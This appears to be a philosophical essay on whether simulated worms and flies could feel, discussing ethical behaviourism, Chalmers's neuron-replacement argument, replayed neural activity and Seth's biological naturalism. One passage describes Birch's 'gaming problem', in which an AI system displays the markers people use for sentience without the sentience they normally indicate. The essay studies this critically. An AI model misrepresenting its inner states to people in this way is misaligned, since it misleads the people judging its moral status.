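| 1 | Down | 9 | 0.20 | 0.64 | Carries on |
| 2 | Down | 8 | 0.20 | 0.11 | Turns |
| 3 | Up | 9 | 0.05 | 0.37 | Carries on |
| 4 | Up | 10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | Carries on |
| 5 | Up | 11 | 0.05 | 0.82 | Carries on |
| 6 | Up | 12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Turns |
| 7 | Down | 11 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Turns |
| 8 | Up | 12 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Carries on |

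The number drawn at step 4 would have turned the worm if it had been descending. Because the chance of turning depends on direction, a run up the gradient lasts 1/0.05 = 20 seconds on average, and a run down lasts 1/0.20 = 5 seconds. The worm spends 80% of its time climbing and gains (20 − 5)/25 = 0.6 steps per second. If the chance of turning were 0.1 in both directions, runs would last ten seconds either way and the worm would make no progress on average.

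An experimenter studying a real worm's path would look for statistics such as long runs towards the source, short runs away from it and a steady drift upwards. The program produces these just by moving the worm, subtracting one concentration from another, setting a probability and sometimes reversing the heading, and no part of it corresponds to a neuron. On the line, ΔC has only two possible values, so the rule is a lookup table with two entries. A two-dimensional version with measured turning rates would match real paths more closely, and it wouldn't need neurons either.

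It would be hard to believe that this program feels hungry or enjoys getting closer to food. Under Danaher's principle, we must then either extend moral concern to the program or stop treating chemotaxis as evidence of feeling in the worm. The second is much more plausible. The worm may still have feelings, since it does many other things and has an entire nervous system, but its ability to find food in this way should hardly change our view of whether it feels anything.

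### Why the copy behaves as it does

Anyone who has written the chemotaxis program knows why the simulated worm turns. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that knowing what causes a behaviour is also evidence about whether feeling lies behind it. He thinks we attribute feelings to animals by an inference to the best explanation. When someone hits a dog and it screams, cowers and avoids that person afterwards, pain is the best explanation. If a robot dog screams and cowers when hit because its makers designed it to, the design already explains the behaviour completely, and adding pain does not improve the explanation.

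The designers would have made the robot scream whether or not it felt anything, so the ratio in the odds formula for markers is one and the screaming should not change our opinion. No designer was trying to reproduce the outward signs of pain in a real dog, so the ratio can be much higher for the same sound. Smids accepts that behaviour is enough to recognise the moral status of other humans.

Smids also treats an animal's body as evidence. Dogs have nerves and brains like ours, which the robot lacks. If someone grows neurons from a rat foetus and connects them to a robot, as the engineer Kevin Warwick has done, we have a reason to wonder about consciousness that an ordinary robot doesn't give us. We know that biological brains can be conscious but don't know whether silicon can be. Smids doesn't claim that silicon could never be conscious.

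Danaher (2022) calls Smids's paper a robust and extensive critique, and in his replies he concedes some of it. He accepts that we can use inferences to the best explanation, and that we need some idea of what grounds moral status to know which behaviour is relevant. He also accepts that people use evidence other than behaviour, but he thinks it is less reliable and can't defeat the behavioural evidence. He had already discussed design, arguing that breeders design animals and that genetic engineers may one day design babies, who would matter as much as other children.

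That last argument misses Smids's point that a particular design can explain a particular behaviour without any feeling. Smids doesn't claim that designed things can't feel. The claim about reliability is also hard to accept in simple cases. For example, the four operations in the chemotaxis program are a more reliable guide to why the simulated worm turns than any amount of watching it.

Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober have generalised the problem in what they call the mimicry argument. Some harmless insects have markings like those of a poisonous species because predators avoid anything that looks that way. The markings are a sign of poison in the original species, but a predator that inferred poison from them in the mimic would be wrong. Similarly, a machine may show outward signs of consciousness because its makers wanted it to resemble conscious beings. We can't infer consciousness from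 those signs in the machine as we could in the beings it resembles. The machine might still be conscious, but we would need some other reason to think so.

An alien spouse seems different from a robot dog because aliens that evolved independently did not get their behaviour by imitating humans. Schwitzgebel and Pober think sophisticated behaviour has plausibly evolved in many places and materials, and that it would be surprising if only we, or a few species like us, were conscious.

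Birch calls a closely related difficulty the gaming problem. An AI system or its designer may learn which signs people treat as criteria for sentience, and the system may then show those signs without the sentience they normally indicate. This can happen without any intention to deceive. He recommends discounting any marker we have reason to think a system has gamed. In Strickland's interview with him, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he says that nobody studying a mouse has to worry that it has learned everything about what humans find persuasive, whereas a language model's training data may contain all of that.

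The philosopher Henry Shevlin raised a version of this objection against Danaher, in which an engineer builds a system that passes the chosen behavioural tests and can do little else. Danaher replies that people can game any test of a mental state, including tests of the body and brain. For example, they can beat a lie detector by controlling their breathing. He recommends using varied tests and updating them. This is sensible advice, but some evidence is still harder to fake than other evidence. Someone who can inspect a program and see that it contains two numbers instead of a simulated nervous system has better evidence than someone who can only test its responses.

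How much the problem affects a simulated worm depends on how someone made it. The behavioural copy recoils from heat because engineers trained it to match worms that do, so the match is very little evidence of feeling, even if nobody wants to deceive people. A connectome copy is different if its makers build it from the wiring and it recoils without their aiming for that. An essay in YFile (2023), York University's news site, argues that if an emulation showed the same pain markers that convinced us the original animal felt pain, we would have good reason to take the possibility of pain seriously. The change from carbon to silicon would not excuse us from taking precautions.

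But connectome copies are often only partly copied from the animal. Modellers who don't know the strengths of the connections may adjust them until the model reproduces the animal's behaviour, and that behaviour is then weaker evidence than behaviour they did not use. Some of the behaviour may also come from outside the simulated brain. In one 2026 demonstration of a virtual fly, the gait came from the model of the body. A good test would therefore use behaviour that played no part in building the copy, and would first check which component produces it.

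Danaher has another argument against giving evidence about mechanisms priority over behaviour. Shevlin imagines a deep-sea slug that behaves as if it were in pain, but only because of local mechanisms in its skin. Most people would doubt that it was suffering. Danaher thinks that people who doubt this are already assuming that mechanisms take priority, which is what the example is supposed to show. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most of us have, yet they behave fairly normally, and we don't doubt that they matter morally. He adds that scientists learned what brain structures do by studying behaviour, for example by finding which injuries cause memory loss.

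He is right that we would know little about brain mechanisms without behaviour, but it doesn't follow that we should always trust behaviour over mechanism when the two conflict. People can tell us that some of their reflexes occur without awareness. If the same sort of circuit produces a movement in another animal, we have a reason to discount that movement as evidence of awareness, even though we learned about the circuit partly from what people said and did. The hydrocephalus cases show that we shouldn't demand one particular anatomy, so we shouldn't dismiss a slug or a worm just because it lacks a cortex.

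### Which behaviour, and for how long

Saying that a simulation reproduces an animal's behaviour means little without specifying which tests it must pass. The chemotaxis program matches a worm on one test, but it crosses a copper barrier as if nothing were there, never gets hungry, and can't learn to associate salt with a lack of food. Even its chemotaxis is incomplete, because it relies only on sharp turns, while a real worm also steers gradually towards a smell.

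The length of the tests matters too. A simulated fly could match a real one for ten minutes and still lack any lasting response to injury. Real flies that had lost a leg were hypersensitive to heat for weeks, so an experimenter would need to injure the simulated fly and watch it for a similar period.

A programmer can fix each failure by adding another rule, but the number of rules grows quickly. Five conditions that are each present or absent, such as hunger, injury, a drug, a barrier and earlier training, give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Writing a separate rule for each combination would recreate Block's table. It is far easier to include a quantity that plays the role of hunger and let it affect everything that hunger affects. A copy that passes demanding tests is therefore more likely to have internal states that play some of the same roles as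 the animal's.

Behavioural tests alone can't ensure that a simulation uses the animal's own mechanism, because two programs can give the same responses in different ways. To tell the mechanisms apart, an experimenter has to interfere with what happens inside. In a living worm, the experimenter could destroy the AWA neurons, which detect the food odour diacetyl, and see what changes. The chemotaxis program has no AWA neurons to destroy. Its programmer could imitate the result by setting the sensitivity to zero, but only after learning from real worms what the result should be. A copy that correctly predicted the effects of destroying any neuron, or any pair of neurons, would need parts that corresponded closely to those neurons. Such tests also rule out a recording that replays a worm's neural activity, because removing one neuron from the recording would leave the rest unchanged.

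Danaher defines behaviour broadly enough to include responses to damage inside the nervous system, which are ordinarily considered evidence about mechanism. If a copy must match all of these responses to pass, matching the animal's behaviour may well be enough for it to deserve the animal's moral status, but only because an ethical behaviourist and a functionalist would then require nearly the same thing.

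A simulation could reproduce the worms' learned preference for cues associated with morphine by using a single number that morphine raises and naloxone keeps low, or by modelling in detail the receptors and the chemistry that follows. If both versions passed all the same tests, we could not tell from their behaviour whether the detail missing from the first version mattered for feeling.

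## Thought experiments about replacing or replaying neurons

Some philosophers and neuroscientists use thought experiments to work out which details of a nervous system matter for feeling. They imagine changing one feature while keeping the rest the same, and ask whether we can believe that experience would disappear.

### Swapping neurons for chips

The best-known case is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is its set of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the current states of the others and on outside inputs. It does not specify what the components are made of.

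The argument starts by assuming that Chalmers is wrong:

1. Suppose a silicon duplicate of a conscious person has the same functional organisation but no experience at all.
2. We could get from the person to the duplicate by swapping one neuron at a time for a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The organisation would stay the same throughout.
3. Along the way, experience would either vanish at a single swap or fade gradually.
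4. It is unlikely to vanish at a single swap. Changing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would then switch a rich experience on and off, and no fundamental law we know of has jumps like that.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid, because judgements depend on functional organisation.
6. It is also unlikely that a conscious and rational person, with nothing wrong with their thinking, could be so mistaken about their own experience.
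7. So the duplicate probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe. Joe complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. Real people do make mistakes like this, such as blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have damaged reasoning and Joe does not. The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know that his experience was fading but be unable to say so. But Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, so nothing in his brain could correspond to the new, horrified thoughts.

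Chalmers uses a companion argument, "dancing qualia", to argue that the duplicate's experiences are also of the same kind as the person's. If the person sees red where the duplicate sees blue, the series must contain two brains that differ by at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in the person's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience, but the person would never notice. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe. He offers both arguments as reasons to find his principle plausible, not as proofs, and he means the principle as a law of nature rather than a truth of logic.

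### The same swaps in a worm

Suppose a worm feels a brief discomfort when it recoils from heat, and we replace its 302 neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each swap changes about a third of one percent of the nervous system. With half the neurons replaced, the worm still crawls, feeds and recoils as before. If the all-silicon worm feels nothing, the discomfort must have vanished or faded during the replacement.

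Step 4 is weaker for a worm than for a person. A single neuron does very little in a human brain, but some of the worm's neurons have functions that few others share. Someone who thinks that a neuron's chemistry matters could say that the worm's discomfort vanishes when chips replace its two ASH neurons, which detect several kinds of harm. Chalmers could answer by replacing each of those neurons a few molecules at a time, but the discomfort might then fade while a single neuron is being replaced. The discomfort may also have been so faint that losing it is a small change.

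Steps 5 and 6 fail altogether for a worm. A worm whose discomfort halved wouldn't be mistaken about anything, because it never had a belief about how much it felt. Chalmers's claim about accurate self-knowledge applies only to beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication", which a worm presumably lacks. The switch in the dancing argument is unpersuasive too, because nobody expects a worm to notice a change in its experience.

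Someone could base the argument on behaviour instead of judgement, but it would be weaker. Chalmers observes that when experience fades in familiar cases, as when a person falls asleep, functioning changes too. In the half-silicon worm, the discomfort would fade while the recoil stayed as strong. This would be odd if discomfort is what makes the worm recoil, but much less odd than Joe's case, because we know that animals can withdraw from harm by reflex without feeling anything.

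A better approach is to argue from people to worms. If the argument shows that material doesn't matter to human experience, it would be strange for material to start mattering in simpler animals. Chalmers discusses a similar gap in people. Someone might not notice a change at the edge of their visual field, so the dancing argument doesn't cover experiences that nobody is attending to. He replies that it would be very unsatisfying if material mattered to those experiences and not to the others. A worm never reflects on any experiences it may have, so the same reply would extend the principle to the worm. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the worm's case depend entirely on the argument about people.

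### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

That argument is open to doubt, because people may not know their own experience as well as it requires. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the front of the brain receives the same input after the switch, it isn't absurd that a person could introspect and miss a real change. Relying on Joe's testimony is also a problem. Anyone who doubts that the silicon duplicate is conscious already thinks it would claim to be conscious either way. Joe's claims come from the same organisation, so it isn't clear why the doubter should trust them more.

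Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that Ned Block, who devised the lookup-table machine, objects more directly that the argument begs the question. Even if replacing the neurons left a person's behaviour unchanged, it would not follow that their experience stayed the same, because whether experience can change without a change in behaviour is the point in dispute.

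Chalmers replies that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its functions stay much the same, so if experience could change without our being able to notice, our own experiences might be changing all the time. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that we would notice, so a critic who gives up that assumption needs another reason to dismiss it. One such reason is that these changes all happen inside living cells. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth, who also rejects the replacement argument, suspects that a conscious artefact would have to be closer to biology than conventional digital computers are.

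Chalmers's reply makes Block's position harder to accept, but it doesn't refute it. The charge is also harder to answer for a worm. In a person, Chalmers can at least point to how strange Joe's false beliefs would be. A worm has no such beliefs, so saying that the same organisation must bring the same feeling comes close to restating the principle.

### Whether a chip can do a neuron's job

Godfrey-Smith objects to step 2. He denies that a part with a different physical make-up could do exactly what a neuron does. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes that used to happen together might fall slightly out of sync. These differences would accumulate as more neurons were swapped, and experience might change with them, at first a little and then a lot. In his view, systems can be more or less similar in function, but no system is a perfect functional duplicate of another.

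Chalmers answered that neurons are noisy. The same input produces outputs that vary within some range, so a chip that stays within that range does as well as the neuron. Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so comparing single responses misses differences that compound over time.

Godfrey-Smith is probably right that the silicon worm would not be an exact duplicate, but this doesn't show that the differences matter. Two living worms also differ in timing by milliseconds, and nobody concludes that one of them may therefore feel nothing. He accepts that his objection leaves open whether a computer could reproduce everything important. The objection removes a reason for thinking that material *can't* matter.

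His positive reason for thinking that it does matter comes partly from an experiment in which flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. They usually attended to the larger. After experimenters paired the smaller one with activation of a reward circuit, the flies were more likely to attend to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains, of 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronized with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on such large-scale electrical patterns together with synaptic connections. A program can calculate these patterns without the computer having them, and he thinks an artificial system would need to actually have them, or something physically similar, to have experiences. He says he doesn't know whether nematodes have them.

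The fly experiment links the rhythm to attention but doesn't show that feeling requires the rhythm. Block asked Godfrey-Smith why the flicker of electric lights, which might disturb such rhythms, has no obvious effect on our experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question but did not answer it.

The philosopher Rosa Cao influenced Godfrey-Smith's view of step 2. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that a part's function limits what it can be made of. The parts in philosophers' examples usually have one well-defined job, but evolution has mixed the brain's signalling with its metabolism. For instance, ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Another example is nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a neuron that releases it can affect neighbours with which it has no synapse. It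 also carries signals from blood vessels to axons. A chip that only sent and received electrical pulses would leave all of this out. To replace the neuron fully, it would also have to make nitric oxide and respond to it, and every such requirement rules out more materials.

The requirements also differ between species. Flies have the enzyme that makes nitric oxide, whereas the worm's genome appears to have no gene for that enzyme, so a worm apparently can't make its own nitric oxide. The builder of a silicon fly would therefore have to consider a mechanism that a silicon worm might not need. Astrocytes, which are supporting cells and not neurons, are another extra requirement for the fly. Cao cites evidence that they help control chemotaxis and startle responses in fruit flies, so a copy with all of the fly's neurons but no astrocytes would be missing something that affects even its behaviour.

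Cao says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle, because the principle leaves open which materials can have a given organisation. Mogensen makes the same point in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. It may be a law of nature that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, and it may also be true that only neurons and cells like them can have the organisation that consciousness needs. The principle would then be true but would give us no reason to think a silicon worm could feel.

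### How fine a copy has to be

The obvious reply is to make a finer copy. A program can track the concentration of nitric oxide at many points in the fly's brain and update each one at every step:

new concentration = old concentration + release + inflow from nearby points − outflow − breakdown

The concentration can then alter how the model neurons respond. Chalmers similarly says that if supporting cells play a real part, they belong in the organisation and must be replaced too. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, but the functionalist can reply that this is an engineering problem.

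Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that functionalism becomes "nearly vacuous" if nobody specifies which level of organisation matters. A brain's organisation includes its chemical organisation. If that counts, anyone who thinks the mind is physical can accept functionalism, including people who think that only brain tissue can be conscious. When the organisation is specified in enough detail, saying that it matters is hard to distinguish from saying that the material matters.

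Cao accepts that very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards the view that only biological systems have minds. She still counts it as functionalism because the material matters only for what it does. A simulated fly might represent nitric oxide with a number that changes the model neurons in the same way the gas changes real ones. That may be enough if nitric oxide matters only because it changes how neurons respond to one another, but it won't be if the gas's effects on actual molecules matter in their own right.

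Chalmers's rule is that the grain must be fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. For a person, that includes everything they would say about their experience, but for a worm it includes only movements, feeding, learning and the like, all of which a fairly coarse model might fix. A worm model that follows the rule could therefore more easily leave out something that matters for feeling. Cao is more optimistic about reproducing narrow capacities in other materials than about reproducing whole minds, because narrow capacities depend on fewer properties. We can't tell from the replacement argument whether a worm's discomfort is a narrow capacity in this sense or depends on most of the worm's chemistry.

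### Playing back a recording

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) reverse the replacement experiment. They keep the neurons and their activity but remove the neurons' effects on each other.

In one thought experiment, a woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it while scientists record every spike in her brain. The scientists then play the recording back through an electrode in each neuron, which forces the neuron's voltage to follow the record and overrides any signals from other neurons. Her brain goes through the same activity, and she presses the button again. The question is whether she experiences green during the replay.

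Anyone who says yes must consider two further steps. In one, the scientists use light to block every synapse, so that no neuron can affect another, while the electrodes still make each neuron fire on schedule. In the other, they cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive elsewhere, and continue the playback. They could go on cutting until the neurons were scattered far apart. Neither step changes the firing, so someone who thinks the firing was enough in the first playback cannot easily say when the experience stops. But it is very hard to believe that scattered, disconnected neurons share an experience of green.

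Experimenters could record the activity of all 302 of a worm's neurons as it recoils from heat, then play the recording back into the same neurons with no heat present, making the worm recoil again. Whether the worm feels discomfort during the playback has practical consequences. Gidon and colleagues point out that if an experimenter used playback to study severe pain in animals, some theories would imply that the animals need welfare protections, while others would imply that they can be treated as if they were under deep anaesthesia.

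Playback is much easier with a simulated worm. A programmer can save the simulation's states to a file and load them again in order. If playing the file produced discomfort, playing it a thousand times would produce a thousand episodes of discomfort, even though the computer would be doing little more than when it plays a film.

Most people will probably conclude that the playback has no welfare. They then need to explain what it lacks, since it reproduces the whole pattern of activity. One candidate is counterfactual structure, meaning the facts about what would have happened under other inputs. Suppose each of the worm's 302 neurons is either on or off in each millisecond. A ten-second recording lists 10,000 patterns, while a working simulation has a rule for what follows each of the 2<sup>302</sup> (about 10<sup>91</sup>) possible patterns.

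Computational functionalists have a further reason to require this structure. If going through the right sequence of states were enough, almost anything that changes could count as running the worm program, because someone could match its successive states to the recording one by one. Philosophers have made this point about rocks, but a rock would not have behaved as the program would if the input had been different.

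### Can unused machinery matter?

Maudlin tries to show that this requirement leads to a contradiction. He imagines a machine, Olympia, that goes through the same states as a supposedly conscious program does on one particular input. Olympia follows a preset course and would go wrong on any other input. A computational functionalist will say that she isn't really running the program and so isn't conscious. Maudlin then adds backup machines that can run the whole program, one of which would take over if the input were different. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* calls the ability they supply "counterfactual sensitivity". The input is never different, so the backups never move. But Olympia and her backups together now meet the definition of running the program, so the functionalist has to say that she is conscious.

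Maudlin thinks this can't be right. He argues that what someone feels at a given time should depend on what is physically happening at that time, so machinery that is idle throughout a toothache can't make the toothache exist. He concludes that no computational theory of consciousness is acceptable.

A functionalist might reply that the backups are connected and ready, unlike an object that is merely nearby. A bridge can be safe today partly because of a support that carries no weight today. But safety is a fact about what would happen under other conditions, and a toothache seems to be an actual event. The functionalist has to say that whether a pain is occurring can depend partly on what would have happened under other conditions, which Maudlin finds incredible.

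Gidon, Aru and Larkum later built a small simulation that raises the same difficulty by limiting which firing patterns are possible. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes five model neurons that all fire when the simulated eye sees green. A device compares each neuron's activity with a recording of this response and injects current only if the two differ. When the eye sees green again, the activity matches the recording, so the device does nothing and the neurons drive one another as usual. But while the device is on, the neurons cannot produce any other pattern.

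The difference is easier to see in an imaginary worm with one heat-sensing neuron, H, and one motor neuron, M, that fires just after H does. The recording was made while the worm was hot.

| Situation | Normal worm | Full playback | Monitoring device switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | H makes M fire | The recording makes both fire | H makes M fire; the device is idle |
| No heat | Neither fires | The recording makes both fire | The device makes both fire |
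| Heat, with H destroyed | M is silent | The recording makes M fire | The device makes M fire |

In the first row, everything that happens in the monitored worm also happens in the normal worm. The two worms differ only in the other two rows, which describe things that may never happen. If feeling requires counterfactual structure, switching on a device that does nothing could remove the worm's discomfort.

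One way to avoid this result is to require only that each state actually cause the next. The normal worm and the monitored worm both meet this requirement when it is hot, but full playback does not, because the recording drives every neuron separately. Olympia fails to meet it with or without her backups, at least if her preset course produces each of her states. This seems the most plausible option, but it has two problems. It gives up computational functionalism in the usual sense, since a computation is defined by the complete table of what would follow each state. It also requires an account of causation that doesn't rely on counterfactuals, and some philosophers think that "H caused M to fire" roughly means that M would not have fired without H.

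For someone building a simulated worm, the two requirements are mostly the same in practice, because both require the program to compute each state from the one before. A program that loads the states from a file reproduces the worm's activity but lacks the structure that matters, whichever kind that turns out to be.

### What counts as a part of the worm

Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it leads to a worm with 302 chips in its body, not to a laptop running a copy of the connectome. Chalmers tries to extend the argument to computers by adding more swaps. Tiny people replace the neurons, and then each takes over more of the others' work, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does everything. Chalmers thinks the experience would survive as long as the causal organisation did, even if it held only among marks on paper. A laptop's processor is in much the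 same position as that last person.

Shiller (2024), in *Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness*, proposes limits that would block this extension. Under these limits, the things that play the roles in a functional organisation must correspond straightforwardly to the material parts of the system, play their roles because of their own internal causal powers, and continue to exist over time.

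A worm's neuron meets all three conditions, but a model neuron in a typical simulation doesn't. It is a few numbers in memory, which the processor reads, recalculates and writes back, perhaps in a different place. The numbers don't act on one another, because the processor makes every change, updating the 302 neurons in turn. The person with the written records fails for the same reason.

Such limits are meant to keep functionalism from implying that far too many things have minds. *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* finds that several plausible limits would prevent digital systems from being conscious under current techniques, even if those systems had the functional organisation of a human brain. It is less clear that these are the right limits. A functionalist could accept a weaker limit that excludes rocks, such as a requirement that each state cause the next,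 and ask why a worm's discomfort should depend on whether a number stays in the same memory cell.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objections that apply only to computational functionalism, leaving digital consciousness possible, from objections that raise a practical obstacle to digital consciousness. Shiller's limits count against the idea that running the right program is enough, whatever the hardware, but an engineer might be able to satisfy them. A circuit board with a separate, lasting circuit for each of the 302 neurons, each acting directly on the circuits it connects to, could satisfy all three, while the same model running on a laptop would satisfy none.

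## Anil Seth's case that simulating an organism is not enough

Anil Seth suspects that only living things can be conscious, and neither the circuit board nor the laptop is alive. He published his argument in April 2025 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints articles alongside other researchers' replies. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical online essay, calls it probably the most developed case for biological naturalism.

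Seth questions whether computation is enough for consciousness, and he also argues that life is necessary for it. Someone could share his doubts about computation without accepting his argument about life. Those doubts alone would be a reason to question whether any of the three simulated worms would be conscious.

### Rainstorms and calculators

The negative argument that Seth gives goes roughly as follows:

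1. A computer can simulate any mechanism, though perhaps only approximately.
2. Simulating something guarantees realising it only if computation is sufficient for that thing.
3. Computation is sufficient for some things, such as adding numbers, but not for others, such as rainstorms and digestion.
4. Nobody has shown that computation is sufficient for consciousness.
5. So simulating the brain mechanisms behind consciousness, even exactly, does not guarantee consciousness.

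A rainstorm consists partly of water and can soak things, and digestion needs real food. A computer that forecasts the weather stays dry.

The argument shows only that a simulation isn't guaranteed to be conscious. In his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth goes further and says that a simulated brain and body will produce consciousness *only if* consciousness is a matter of computation. This doesn't quite follow. A laptop simulating a bonfire gets warm, though not because of what it is simulating. A computer simulating a worm might likewise be conscious because of its hardware. Few people would think this likely, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

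*contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers the counterexample that a simulated calculator really adds and a simulated Atari console really lets you play its games. Seth can accept both cases, because what a calculator does is a computation. To use the example against him, someone would have to show that feeling is a computation too. A contributor suggests that consciousness may be similar in nature to thinking, which seems computational, but admits to not having seen a compelling version of this argument. The argument would be even weaker for a worm, whose discomfort, if it has any, presumably involves very little thinking.

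Another reply is that a simulated storm would feel wet to a creature inside the simulation, and seems dry to us only because we are outside it. Seth answers that this assumes computation is sufficient for experience, which is the point in dispute. He is right, and the same objection applies to the claim that simulated heat hurts a simulated worm.

But the rainstorm comparison doesn't prove Seth right either. We know the forecasting computer is dry because we can touch it. We have no such test for feeling, and if a simulated worm had feelings, we wouldn't expect to notice them from outside, just as we can't directly observe a living worm's.

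Seth treats intelligence differently, because it is mostly about what a system does. Computers do play chess, and he allows that an accurate enough simulation of an intelligent process may be intelligent. So a simulated worm that starts avoiding salt after finding no food near it may really have learned something, even though it has not really eaten anything or laid an egg. The dispute about the copy link is over whether discomfort is more like learning or eating.

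### Whether a nervous system computes

Much therefore depends on computational functionalism, and Seth gives several reasons to doubt it. He uses "computation" in Alan Turing's 1936 sense of following a finite set of rules to turn one string of symbols into another.

Seth argues that simulating an organism is not enough partly because brains lack the sharp division between software and hardware that computers have. Engineers designed computers so that the same program would do the same thing on different machines. Brains evolved without any selection pressure to make one animal's neural activity transferable to another's brain. When a neuron fires, chemicals spread and connections change strength, so the activity alters the brain that produces it.

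Another reason is that a Turing computation depends only on the order of its steps, not on how long they take. A program that simulates a worm's recoil could take a millisecond, or pause for a million years between steps, and it would still be the same computation. A living worm can't pause like this, because its cells have to keep working to avoid decay. Seth adds that experience seems to flow rather than jump from one state to the next. A functionalist can reply that the slow simulation would have its discomfort slowly, and that a process made of steps might still seem continuous to the one undergoing it. This reply doesn't prove that the slow worm feels anything, only that the difference in timing doesn't rule it out.

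Seth also borrows the example of a steam engine's governor from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder. The governor has two heavy balls on arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam. Nothing in the governor calculates how far to close the valve. Seth thinks that whatever matters for consciousness in the brain may work similarly.

The centrifugal governor is a good example of control without computation. However, a computer wired to the valve could also keep the engine at the right speed. It would be an adequate replacement unless we cared about the swinging balls themselves. We can't tell from this example whether feeling is more like the engine's speed or the swinging of the balls.

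Researchers can at least measure how far a nervous system's activity is independent of its chemistry. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because the fine details make no difference at the scale of the bridge. Seth describes measures of whether a system has this kind of independence. For a worm, the condition would be

P(next neural state | neural state now, chemistry now) = P(next neural state | neural state now)

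If the equation holds, knowing the chemistry would not improve predictions of the neural activity. A connectome copy needs this to be at least nearly true. Seth expects evolved systems to meet the condition only partly, if at all. Nitric oxide in the fly illustrates why, since gas released now can change how neurons respond later. Even if a worm met the condition perfectly, feeling might still depend on the chemistry, because the equation is only about predicting neural activity and nobody has shown that feeling depends on neural activity alone.

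### What more detail would and would not change

Functionalists usually respond to missing chemistry by adding it to the program. In *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the interviewer told Seth she found it plausible that someone could write a program that does what glia, the brain's supporting cells, do and connect it to a program that does what neurons do. Seth replied that we can simulate at any level of detail we like, but that expecting the result to be conscious assumes that computation is sufficient for consciousness. A simulation doesn't necessarily have the properties of what it simulates, since even a fully detailed simulation of a storm isn't wet.

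Seth argues that adding detail to a simulated animal does not help settle whether the simulation realises what it models. He does not claim that a more detailed simulation has more welfare.

The misreading may come from Seth's separate claim that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. He means changes to the machine itself, such as neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work more like neurons. He calls this *implementing* a mechanism, as opposed to simulating it. If someone implemented the mechanisms of consciousness at the right level of detail, the result would by definition be conscious. He accepts that the boundary between implementing and simulating is blurred, because a physical or analogue model can share some of the original's properties.

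Detail can still affect how likely it is that a copy feels anything. Ignoring the possibility that the computer is conscious for some unrelated reason, and supposing that the living worm does feel,

P(the copy feels) = P(computation is sufficient) × P(the copy performs the right computations, if computation is sufficient)

Seth gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that computation is sufficient for feeling, and that the chance of performing the right computations is 5% for the behavioural copy, 30% for the connectome copy and 90% for the molecular copy. The chances that these copies feel anything are then 1%, 6% and 18%. More detail raises the probability, but never above the 20% chance that computation is sufficient. The added detail also does not affect how good or bad the worm's experiences would be.

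In the 2026 essay, Seth claims that people who hope to upload themselves into very detailed simulations are close to contradicting themselves. If a simple network of artificial neurons isn't enough, he says, that suggests that things other than computation matter, and then a detailed simulation shouldn't be enough either. But a simple network might fail because it performs the wrong computations, and a more detailed simulation could perform the right ones. For example, someone might want to include nitric oxide because it changes which computations the neurons perform.

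### From perception to staying alive

Seth's positive argument begins with perception. White paper looks white both indoors and outdoors, although the light reaching the eye is quite different, so the brain must do more than register the light. According to *predictive processing*, the theory Seth favours, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and adjusts to reduce the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual signals. Seth holds that we experience the brain's resulting best guess about the world. He calls this a "controlled hallucination".

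The brain also has to guess what is happening inside the body, but for a different purpose. It needs to know whether things like blood pressure and oxygen are at safe levels. It doesn't need to know the shape of the spleen, which we don't feel. Seth proposes that emotions and moods are the brain's best guesses about how well this regulation is going. That would explain why they have valence, meaning that they feel good or bad, while seeing a chair usually doesn't.

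A prediction about the body can also serve as a target. Suppose the brain predicts a blood pressure of 100 and the signals indicate 90. It could remove the error by lowering its prediction to 90, or by tightening the blood vessels until the pressure reaches 100. Tightening the vessels stops people from fainting when they stand up. When a system acts to make its predictions come true, researchers call this *active inference*. Seth thinks brains may have evolved to predict mainly because prediction helps them regulate the body and so keep the animal alive.

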